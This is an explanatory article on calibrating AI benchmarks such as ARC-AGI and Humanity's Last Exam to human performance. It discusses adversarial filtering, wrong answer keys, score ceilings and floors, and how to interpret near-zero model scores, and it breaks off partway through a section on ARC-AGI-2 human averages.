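# Calibrating AI benchmarks to human performance when models start near zero

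## What does it mean to calibrate a benchmark to human performance?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a system's answers, usually as a percentage, so that anyone can compare models on the same tasks. Most interest is in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which come from a few companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

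A score of 40% means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks are, so researchers usually give the same tasks to people. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on a benchmark under specified conditions. In human calibration, the benchmark's makers also use results from human testers to choose its tasks and define what its scores mean. Calibration is hardest when the best models score close to 0% at publication while people, according to the makers, score 100%.

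The definition calls for a "stated group" and "stated conditions", and many benchmark papers leave both out. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduce benchmarks for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. Fifty-two report no human baseline, and another 28 give a human score without the number of people behind it. The study then measured how much test conditions matter, using 960 image-question pairs from ten benchmarks. Online participants got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Of the twenty models tested, thirteen beat people in the first condition and six beat them in the second. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, already asked developers to state how many people took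 part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's.

### The ARC-AGI tasks

The ARC-AGI series (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) offers the fullest evidence on human calibration, because its makers published data on their human testers.

François Chollet (2019) introduced the original corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, 3.3 on average, and the same unstated rule turns input into output in every pair. The rule might complete a symmetrical pattern, or extend a diagonal line so that it rebounds off a red obstacle. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new input grid, choosing the output's height, width and the colour of each cell. Grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells,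 in up to ten colours. The solver has three trials per test grid, only an exact match counts, and the score is the fraction of tasks solved. Chollet tried to limit the knowledge a solver needs to "Core Knowledge", the notions people have more or less from birth: objects and their persistence, goals, small numbers and elementary geometry. The tasks involve no language or facts about the world.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, runs the series and its competitions. It released the next version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) kept the grids and the unstated rules but made the rules harder to find and apply. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and place each in a hole of the same shape. In others, each step depends on the result of the previous one, a detail of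 the grid changes how the rule applies, or a symbol has a meaning defined only in that task. The designers also tried to exclude tasks that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of simple transformations.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games, called environments, each divided into levels (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and the selection of a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so finishing a game is not enough for full marks. The foundation published 25 environments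 as a demonstration and kept 110 back for testing. At the launch on 25 March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) announced: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%."

### What human testers are for

Human testers do several jobs for a benchmark, and these jobs are easy to confuse because the same sessions can serve all of them.

One use of human testing is to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by the share of participants who got it fully right. They then divided the tasks into public and private sets whose average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. They put tasks that nearly everyone solved into the training set. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers worked more like a games company testing a game. They looked for levels where many players dropped out, watched replays to see where players got stuck, and reworked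 the environment.

Testers also show that a task can be solved at all, and this takes very few people. Chollet reported in 2019 that at least one of three "high-IQ humans" had solved each ARC task, which he took to demonstrate feasibility, and ARC-AGI-3 required at least two of ten testers to complete an environment. So few successes are respectable evidence when the solver has to produce an entire grid or win a game that random play almost never wins. They would be worthless on a test with two answer options, where half the testers would be expected to succeed by guessing.

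Setting the score that counts as "human level" requires a reference group, the people whose performance the benchmark treats as human level, and a decision about which of their results to use, whether the average, the best, or something in between. The score therefore depends on who the testers were, how hard they tried and what happened to those who failed. These factors have little effect on an existence proof.

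Human scores collected for one purpose tend to be reused for another. Kang and colleagues compared their results with human scores from the original papers for three of their ten benchmarks. For V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the original paper reports human accuracy of 98.95%, while participants' best accuracy in the new study was 60.6%. The two figures are not strictly comparable. The new study used a sample of 96 questions on a display of fixed size, and some details may have been too small to see, although it also cut the answer options to two, which should have made the task easier. Kang and colleagues believe the original scores were meant only to show that people could do the tasks. Treating 98.95% as the level a model must reach to equal people goes beyond that purpose.

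### Floor and ceiling

A floor effect occurs when scores are so close to the minimum that a test cannot distinguish between weak performers. Suppose one model solves one in 200 tasks of a certain kind and another solves one in 1,000. On a test of 100 such tasks, the better model will score zero about 61% of the time and the worse one about 90% of the time, so the test will usually not show the fivefold difference between them.

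Item response theory, the part of psychometrics that models ability and difficulty together, makes the point more general. In its common two-parameter form, a test taker of ability θ solves a question of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a expresses how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. The information that the answer gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest at exactly that point, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this fact to pick informative questions for each model. With a = 1, a well-matched question yields 0.25 units of information. A question five units too hard yields less than 0.007, so it takes almost forty of them to learn as much.

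*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) raised the concern that the original ARC tasks might be too difficult for machines to reveal real progress. Chollet and colleagues address this on ARC-AGI-2 by generally not treating accuracies below 5% as meaningful, since a crude heuristic or an accidental fit can produce them.

The floor hides differences between tasks as well as between models. Testers estimate a task's difficulty from who solves it. If every model fails every task, a task just beyond current models has the same record as one that models won't solve for a decade, and any sufficiently high difficulty b fits both. Even when models solve some tasks, the small number of models limits how precisely testers can estimate difficulty. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), estimates of question difficulty from tens or hundreds of models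 can be much less precise than estimates from large groups of people.

The ceiling, at the other end of the scale, is the highest score a perfect test taker could get, given the errors and ambiguities in the test. It can be well below 100%. *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) attributes some of the loss to underspecified questions, for which even a strong model cannot determine a clear answer. Wrong or arguable answer keys also lower the ceiling. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, worse than tossing a coin. These questions are matters of judgement, and the researchers set ARC-AGI apart as a test with different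 goals. But ARC-AGI's grid puzzles have a mild form of the same problem, and Chollet allowed three trials partly because a task "may be slightly ambiguous".

Once models do well on a benchmark, their errors help to locate the highest achievable score, because a question that every strong model gets "wrong" in the same way may be flawed. This check isn't available when models start near zero, since they would score about the same whether fifteen tasks in a hundred were broken or none were. Designers can still inspect their own tasks, and the ARC-AGI-3 team had software replay recordings of winning play to confirm that its environments worked. But a replay shows only that someone who already knows the rules can win. At launch, only tests with people can show whether a newcomer can discover the rules.

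### What validity means

In everyday speech, a valid test measures what it should. Psychometricians once called a test valid for anything its scores correlated with. Chollet used the word similarly in 2019, defining validity as how well performance on a test predicts performance elsewhere. He listed "Test validity is not established" among the weaknesses of ARC and proposed large studies on people to investigate it.

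The modern concept of validity is broader. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) argued that validity belongs to the meaning of test scores and the actions based on them, rather than to the test itself. Scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the questions, so an interpretation that holds for one group may fail for another. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional bodies publish jointly, likewise define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. They reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test".

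Messick names two main threats to a test's validity. A test may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which he calls construct underrepresentation. Its scores may also depend on something extraneous, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance, as when poor reading lowers a pupil's score on a science test. Extraneous factors can raise or lower scores, and a comparison between people and models can be distorted in both ways at once. A confusing interface would make ARC-AGI-3 harder for people for reasons unrelated to reasoning, which would lower the human baseline. Training on thousands of similar puzzles would make the test easier for a model and raise its score.

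Michael Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a procedure. One writes out the claim as an argument, including every inference and assumption between the test response and the conclusion, and then asks how well the evidence supports each step. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises the usual chain, which runs from observed performance to a score, then to performance on similar tasks in general, then to performance in the real domain, and finally to a decision. For ARC-AGI-3, the chain would run from a model's moves in the test environments to its performance on similar games that nobody has built yet, and then to its ability to learn unfamiliar skills outside games. Kane holds that more ambitious claims need more support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this rule to machine learning, where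 researchers often start from the broadest inference.

Messick also allows for cases where some of the usual evidence is unavailable. If all scores fall within a very narrow range, correlating them with anything else cannot teach us much, and other evidence has to make up for it. Model scores on a new benchmark where models start near zero are an extreme case.

### Three claims about human and model scores

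Asking whether a benchmark "is calibrated to humans" is therefore too vague. At least three interpretations are in circulation:

- People can solve these tasks.
- A typical person gets this score.
- A model with this score matches people.

The material around ARC-AGI-3 makes three kinds of claim. The foundation's paper states that humans "can solve 100% of the environments", which is a claim about the tasks. The launch announcement states that "Humans score 100%", which reads like a claim about how people perform. The paper also counts the benchmark as beaten when a system matches or exceeds human action efficiency on environments it has never seen, which is a claim about models relative to people.

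The most modest of these claims is that people can solve the tasks. A couple of successes on each task can establish this, even if most people who tried gave up. The claim that a typical person gets a certain score can be false even when people can solve every task. Because it describes a population, it needs a sample that resembles that population and an account of every failed and abandoned attempt.

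To claim human parity, meaning that a model matches people, a benchmark needs a sound human figure, the same test for people and the model, and a model score that comes from the ability in question. "Matches" can also mean different things. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which is equal accuracy, from human-like performance, which includes similar errors and similar uncertainty. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee similar errors. In the study by Kang and colleagues, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even with the question first and unlimited time, and individual models missed as many as 353 that most people got right. A benchmark that reports one percentage for people and one for models can at best support a claim about human-level performance, and only for the people and conditions behind the human number.

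## Why do models score near zero at launch, and what does that do to the ceiling?

Frontier models scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. A score that low can have four causes. The models may lack the ability the benchmark tests. The makers may have kept some questions because models got them wrong. The scoring rule may give no credit for partial success. Or the software between the model and the task may prevent the model from using an ability it has. Several of these causes can apply to one benchmark, and the score alone doesn't show which ones do.

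All-or-nothing scoring can keep scores near zero even while models improve. Suppose a task has ten parts, a test taker has the same independent chance of getting each part right, and only a perfect result counts. At 60% per part, the test taker completes 0.6% of tasks. At 80% the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. If the underlying skill improved steadily, the score would stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. The rule also widens the gap between people and models. A person who gets 98% of the parts right completes 82% of the tasks, so an 18-point lead per part over the 80% model becomes a 71-point lead in the score.

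Many current benchmarks score this way. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, uses a coding benchmark in which an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero, and a science benchmark in which a task passes only if all its tests pass. On GDP.pdf, where a model answers questions about long documents and must satisfy the whole grading rubric, the best model reached 33% in October 2026. The ARC-AGI grid puzzles accept only an exact match, and ARC-AGI-3 squares its ratio of human to model actions, which makes low scores even lower. Strict rules are often reasonable, since a program that mostly works may be useless. But a model that scores zero under such a rule may have done a good part of many tasks without finishing any.

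An interface can lower scores more crudely. About 14% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test for AI models, come with an image. A model that reads only text would miss nearly all of these no matter how much it knew, so the makers tested DeepSeek R1, a text-only model, only on the remaining questions. The harness, the software that passes inputs to a model and stores its memory, can lower scores in subtler ways.

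### Keeping the questions that models fail

Adversarial filtering means keeping only the questions that chosen AI models got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a large and well-documented example, has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

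A contributor, usually a researcher or someone with a graduate degree, wrote a question with a short, checkable answer and an explanation. The organisers' software put the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and to two more models if it had no image. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 questions survived out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve them and narrowed the pool to about 6,000. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions from that pool, including some for a private set. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

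This procedure removes easy questions, but it also removes questions that a model happened to get right and keeps others that it happened to get wrong. For example, a model that solves each of 1,000 questions 30% of the time will solve about 300 of them in one run. Deleting those leaves about 700 questions, on which its recorded score is 0%. If the same model attempts those questions again, it will solve about 210 of them, or 30%.

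The rebound is smaller when some questions are much harder than others. Let p be the model's chance of solving a question, with mean μ and variance σ² across the original pool. After one run and the deletion of every success, the expected score on a second run is

μ − σ² / (1 − μ).

If every question has p = 0.3, the variance in p is zero and the model scores 30% on a second run of the questions it failed. If half the questions have p = 0.6 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 30%, but the second run gives 17%. If the model always solves 300 questions and never solves the other 700, the second run gives zero. The recorded 0% is accurate only in this last case.

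Retries add to the effect. If four models each have an independent 30% chance of solving a question, all four will fail it 24% of the time. A contributor who submits five slightly different versions then has about a 75% chance of getting at least one through. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to alter a question, for instance by changing the number of answer options, when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This is a sensible defence against lucky guesses, but it also gives the models another chance to fail through bad luck.

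The launch scores come from fresh runs on the finished set, so they include the rebound. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers and to lucky guesses. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed blindly on those and failed everything else could expect to score up to 4.8%. Three of the four models scored less than that, which supports the explanation. The researchers warn that small changes close to zero "are not strongly indicative of progress".

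Filtering does not explain all of the low scores. DeepSeek R1, which was not among the filtering models, scored 8.5% on the text questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released after the benchmark was public, scored 7.8%. If the filtering models had only missed these questions by chance, other models should have scored much higher. The comparison is imperfect because models from different companies may fail on the same questions for the same reasons. Still, it suggests that in early 2025 models lacked most of the knowledge and reasoning that these questions need.

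### A filter that leaves high scores

Adversarial filtering does not necessarily push model scores to zero. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, collects questions that people find easy. In one, the model counts the coffee mugs without steam in the foreground of a picture. In another, it lists the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

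The researchers ran each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it if at least one model made at least one mistake. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has about a 34% chance of making at least one mistake in four tries, and five such models have an 88% chance of making at least one in twenty. The rule therefore mainly removes questions that current models almost never miss. The finished benchmark has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related prompts, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

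Most of the remaining difficulty comes from the scoring. The same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the related prompts in a family. The weakest of the twelve models in the main comparison scored 18.6% under this rule, although it could solve at least 98.5% of the families when any success among several tries was enough. Its score of 18.6% therefore measures its consistency and badly understates what it is able to solve.

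The two exams also rest on different evidence about human performance. Phan and colleagues compare models with an "expert human frontier", but their table of results lists only models. Their human evidence is that an expert wrote each question, supplied an answer and persuaded reviewers to accept it. The sample questions include translating a Palmyrene inscription, counting the tendons that attach to a small bone in a hummingbird, and solving a problem in category theory. No individual could be expected to do all three, so a model that scored 90% would have come closer to matching a group of experts from different fields than a single person.

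For Humanity's First Exam, reviewers had to agree that people could easily solve each original question without special expertise, that the task and the failure were easy to explain, and that a model's failure would look absurd. These are reviewers' judgements, not test results. Requiring absurd failures also makes the questions a poor sample of everyday tasks, because it favours the kind of mistake people share on social media, where the researchers began their search. Collection continues on the same principle. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google opened a three-week public contest with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still fail.

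### Why wrong answer keys survive

The filter removes a question when a model's answer matches the official one. If the official answer is wrong, a model's correct answer counts as a failure and the question stays. Filtering therefore raises the share of questions with wrong official answers.

Suppose that 50 questions in a pool of 1,000 have wrong keys, and that a model solves 80% of the 950 sound ones. Filtering deletes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. All 50 faulty questions stay, assuming that the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. Of the 240 questions left, about 21% are faulty, so a perfect test taker would score about 79%. In general, if a share f of the pool is faulty and the model solves a share s of the sound questions, the faulty share after filtering is

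f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s)).

The next table applies this formula to a pool in which 5% of the answer keys are wrong. The last column is for a person who solves 95% of sound questions, assuming the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

| Sound questions the model solves | Faulty share after filtering | Ceiling | The person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 86% |
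| 80% | 21% | 79% | 75% |
| 90% | 34% | 66% | 62% |
| 95% | 51% | 49% | 46% |

Stronger models make the problem worse. If benchmark makers use a very capable model to find questions that are still hard, the most common reason for failure in the resulting set may be a mistake by the question writer. The human score also falls, even though people are no worse at the task. A human baseline measured before filtering therefore doesn't apply to the filtered set.

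A model can score above the ceiling by making the same mistakes as the question writers, or by having seen the official answers in training. A score clearly above a well-estimated ceiling is therefore a reason to suspect one or the other.

Even a small share of wrong answer keys among the submissions would have been enough to seriously damage Humanity's Last Exam. If just under 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys, and all of those got past the models, they would make up more than 15% of the 13,000 questions that remained. This figure is only an illustration, since contributors may have submitted several versions of one question and reviewers later removed some errors. But the reviewers had a hard job, because prizes went to people whose questions the models failed, and models almost always fail a question with a wrong answer key.

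### What audits found in Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for science, published an audit in which a literature-search agent and independent experts checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos traces the errors to how the organisers selected questions. Hurried review probably contributed. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. Phan and colleagues write that they did not expect reviewers to verify every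 solution, because many of the submissions were so specialised.

The benchmark's organisers estimated lower figures. Before release, they had students from leading American universities fully solve 200 of the questions. Organisers, question authors and auditors discussed each apparent error until they agreed, and the organisers then removed or revised questions with similar faults. After a second round with 200 new questions, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public set. The figure was about 18% in a later review of biology, chemistry and health questions.

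A good part of the difference seems to be due to procedure. Phan and colleagues report that their 18% would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that settled whether the answer was valid. Phan and colleagues also argue that outside reviewers misread some multiple-choice questions, which ask for the most plausible of the listed options, not the best possible answer. These are fair points against counting every objection as an error. But discussion until consensus has its own bias, because the question's writer takes part and has an interest in keeping the question. The true rate for these subjects probably lies between the makers' figure and FutureHouse's.

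The most thorough revision so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a group at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. The group accepted 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because settling them would take outside authorities, unusual assumptions or an agreement that the experts had not reached. It kept a question unchanged only if it found no fault in the question or answer and no serious ambiguity, and its list of defects includes mistakes in notation, so the three quarters of questions that were repaired or left uncertain did not necessarily have wrong answers.

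The effect on scores is a better guide to how much the errors matter. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose original statement or answer was wrong. If those questions accounted for the whole improvement, they would make up between a sixth and a third of the set, more than the makers' figure of 15.4%.

Zhai and colleagues had several frontier models attempt each question eight times and compared their answers with the key to find extreme disagreements. Models also proposed repairs, but experts made the final decisions, and the group treated the models' answers only as supporting evidence. Even so, checking disagreements is more likely to find wrong keys that lower the models' scores than wrong keys that the models happen to match. Some of the gain may come from this imbalance.

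The makers have also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model answers every question once, without tools. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on reasoning, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% on knowledge and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. The lower knowledge scores could mean that the models lack the knowledge, or that the knowledge questions have a lower ceiling. The scores fit both explanations without an error rate for each half.

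The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the original 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* is 54.8%, plus or minus about two points. If experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers and all of those answers are wrong, the ceiling is about 85%, and the leading model has scored nearly two thirds of that. The 68% on HLE-Diamond is 13 points higher, but the gap doesn't show how much cleaning raises scores, because the questions differ and the leading models may too. A third version, HLE-Rolling, combines both kinds of change. Its makers corrected questions for a year and then, in September 2026, also replaced some easy ones with harder ones from their reserve.

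### Checking the ceiling when no model succeeds

Zhai and colleagues had help from capable models. When a benchmark launches with scores near zero, people have to do all the checking.

The best check is to have someone qualified solve the question without seeing the official answer. If two people working separately reach the same answer and it differs from the official one, the official one is probably wrong. If both reach the official answer, the question is very likely sound, as long as the answer is hard to guess. Failure is harder to interpret because the question may be faulty or the solvers may not have been good enough. The second explanation is always possible on a test of graduate-level research knowledge.

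Several experts who answer a question independently and then compare notes will expose a different fault, which is that the question has defensible answers besides the official one. A single careful solver might not notice this. Benchmark makers need to publish how they count disagreement, because different counting methods can produce different rates from the same reviews, as with the 18% and 25% for Humanity's Last Exam.

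The easiest method is to read the official solution and look for a mistake. This works well when mistakes are visible on the page, as in an algebraic derivation. It works less well for a claim about an insect's habits, because a false explanation can still be fluent, and the reader has to search the literature to check it. Readers who already know the official answer may also be too quick to accept it.

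To estimate the ceiling, the makers can run any of these checks on a random sample of the benchmark. If about 15% of 200 sampled questions are faulty, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, which puts the ceiling between roughly 80% and 90%. That is precise enough to interpret a score of 55%, but not to tell whether a model at 83% still has room to improve on the benchmark. A sample also doesn't identify the faulty questions outside it.

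Benchmarks that test people on every task can check their answer keys in the process. When two testers independently solve an ARC-AGI grid puzzle, they reproduce its answer key, so a puzzle with a wrong key would be unlikely to pass. Humanity's Last Exam has no record of independent solutions for each question, so it had to estimate its ceiling afterwards.

### Arguments for and against filtering

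The main argument for adversarial filtering is that it saves money and experts' time. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by the time Phan and colleagues designed their exam. A question that every model answers correctly costs money to run but doesn't help distinguish between models. An automatic check also spares experts, whose time is scarce, from reviewing thousands of such questions.

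A mild filter can achieve this saving with little distortion. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had all solved in all five attempts, and it uses the remaining 40. The seven models tied on every dropped question, so the cut could not change their order, but it does change their percentages. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40 and would score 84% on the full set if it also solved the other 30.

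Samuel Bowman and George Dahl made the best-known case against the stronger kind of filtering in 2021, in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argued that it guarantees low scores for current models without making the test a better measure of the ability in question. Filtering removes whatever the chosen models already do well, even if it is an essential part of the skill. For example, a reading test with no ordinary sentences no longer measures reading. Messick's term for this is construct underrepresentation. The low score reflects only the part of the skill that is still tested, although the benchmark is named after the whole skill.

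Jason Phang and colleagues tested filtering in the same year, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered existing test sets with each of 18 models. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the evaluated models was unstable and depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. Filtering also selected a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels. The same mechanism was at work in the example with the wrong answer keys, and it appeared in ordinary language tests years before the dispute over Humanity's Last Exam.

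Filtering tasks by who solved them can also distort human calibration by making a person look better than an equally able model. Benchmark makers who require that people can solve every task discard the ones people failed, and those who filter adversarially discard the ones models solved. Suppose makers do both, using one person and one model who each have an independent 50% chance of solving any given task. About a quarter of the tasks will remain, and on those the person's recorded score will be 100% and the model's 0%. If both take the test again, both will score about 50%.

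Real benchmarks are far less extreme than this example, and a large gap that persists in a fresh test with new people and new models is real. But the example shows why final scores, for both people and models, have to come from a fresh test and not from the sessions that decided which tasks to keep.

### What a score of zero can establish

Suppose now that the makers chose the tasks without looking at a model's results, and that the model then failed all of them. How low must its true success rate be? If the rate is p, the chance of n failures in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level:

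p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a model scores zero on 55 tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is 5.3%. The limit is about 3% for 100 tasks and 0.3% for 1,000. A model that can solve one task in twenty would score zero on the 55-task test about 6% of the time. A model that scores zero on a short test may therefore still be useful in practice, since a user who can recognise a correct answer may be happy to let it try twenty times.

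The calculation assumes that tasks are independent, but benchmark tasks often come in groups. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a player who never discovers the rules of a game will fail the whole game. If 55 levels belong to eleven games, and players either pass or fail all the levels of a game together, the test contains only eleven independent trials, so the limit rises from 5% to about 24%. Benchmark makers should report the number of separate games or question families as well as the number of items.

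Small differences near zero are just as uncertain. Suppose one model solves none of the 55 tasks and a newer one solves five. If the two were equally able, each would have an even chance of being the one to solve each of those five tasks, and the same model would solve all five about 6% of the time. With six tasks, the chance falls to 3%. The newer model would therefore have to solve six tasks, or 11%, before its lead over a model that solved none was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

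The formula doesn't work if the makers deleted every task that the model solved, because the model then scores zero on the rest whatever its success rate. It applies again only when the model makes a new attempt, or when someone tests a model that wasn't used to choose the tasks.

### Problems that no person has solved

Some tasks have no human score. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. A benchmark could consist entirely of open problems like this. A computer can check a formal proof, so scoring can be very reliable without an answer key.

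A set of unsolved math problems provides no human performance to calibrate to. The human score is zero by definition, and unlike an ordinary human baseline, it comes with no record of how many mathematicians tried each problem or for how long. The ceiling is also unknown, because some of the problems may have no solution in the form the question requires. A model that scores 0% has done as well as every person so far, and solving even one problem would put it ahead of everyone on that problem. The useful result is therefore the list of problems the model solved.

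## What does it mean to say that humans score 100%?

ARC Prize reports a human score of 100% for both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Both figures are based on panel solvability, not on any one person's score. Under this rule, a task counts as solvable if at least a set number of testers in a group solve it. That number is two for both benchmarks, so a task that two of ten testers solve adds as much to the 100% as a task that all ten solve.

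### ARC-AGI-1: two testers and 1,729 crowd workers

On ARC-AGI-1, individuals did achieve near-perfect scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private evaluation tasks and together solved all of them. The set had 100 tasks, so one tester missed three and the other missed two. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, there was a 94% chance that they would have no missed task in common, so the joint 100% adds little to the individual scores. The two were probably strong solvers. Chollet and colleagues attribute scores above 97% to people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution".

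LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested a much broader group in *H-ARC*. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five random tasks from either the public training set or the public evaluation set, which have 400 tasks each. On average, ten to twelve people completed each task. Participants had three attempts per task and learned after each attempt whether their answer was right. The next table shows the average success rate and the share of tasks that at least one person solved.

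| Attempts allowed | Training: average | Training: solved by someone | Evaluation: average | Evaluation: solved by someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 96.8% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 98.5% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 98.8% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

The same answers therefore give a human score of 64% or 99% on the evaluation set, depending on how one counts. About a third of the workers solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none. Some workers left early, so LeGris and colleagues put the evaluation average between 55.9%, if all the missing answers would have been wrong, and 68.9%, if all would have been right.

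The two private testers must have done so much better because of differences in the people and the conditions, not because their tasks were easier. According to Chollet and colleagues, the public evaluation set has generally proved easier than the private one.

### ARC-AGI-2: several averages from one study

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation ran its own study, mostly in San Diego. In 515 sessions, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. A test pair is one test input with its hidden output, and about a third of the tasks had more than one.

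At the launch of ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) published two human scores for it: 100% for "at least 2 humans" and 60% for the average. The same table lists 98% and 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues write that people could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost instantly, while all the ARC-AGI-2 tasks take deliberate thought, so the rise from 98% to 100% doesn't mean that the new tasks are easier for people.

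The averages are not quite comparable either. ARC Prize describes the scores in the table as results after two attempts, but 64.2% is the H-ARC average after three. After two attempts, the H-ARC average is 60.2%, almost the same as the 60% for ARC-AGI-2. This doesn't show that the two benchmarks are equally hard, because H-ARC tested online workers while ARC-AGI-2 tested people in a supervised room.

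The 60% is one of several averages for ARC-AGI-2:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 75% | Success rate on the final tasks, averaged task by task |
| 66% | Average on the 120 public evaluation tasks |
| 62% | Share of all attempts that succeeded, including attempts at rejected tasks |
| 60% | Average on the semi-private set, as announced at launch |
| 53% or less | Average number of solvers per semi-private task, divided by nine or ten testers |

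ARC Prize did not show how it calculated the 60%. Testing continued until May 2025, so the March figure is probably based on incomplete data. The 66% appears in the benchmark's public repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*. The 75% may be higher because the final benchmark includes the easier training set.

The description of the 66% figure has also changed. In 2025, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the average test-taker solved 66% of the tasks they attempted. In the January 2026 version, 66% is the share of attempted test pairs that people completed across all attempts. That doesn't match the 62% in the same paper, unless the 66% excludes the rejected tasks.

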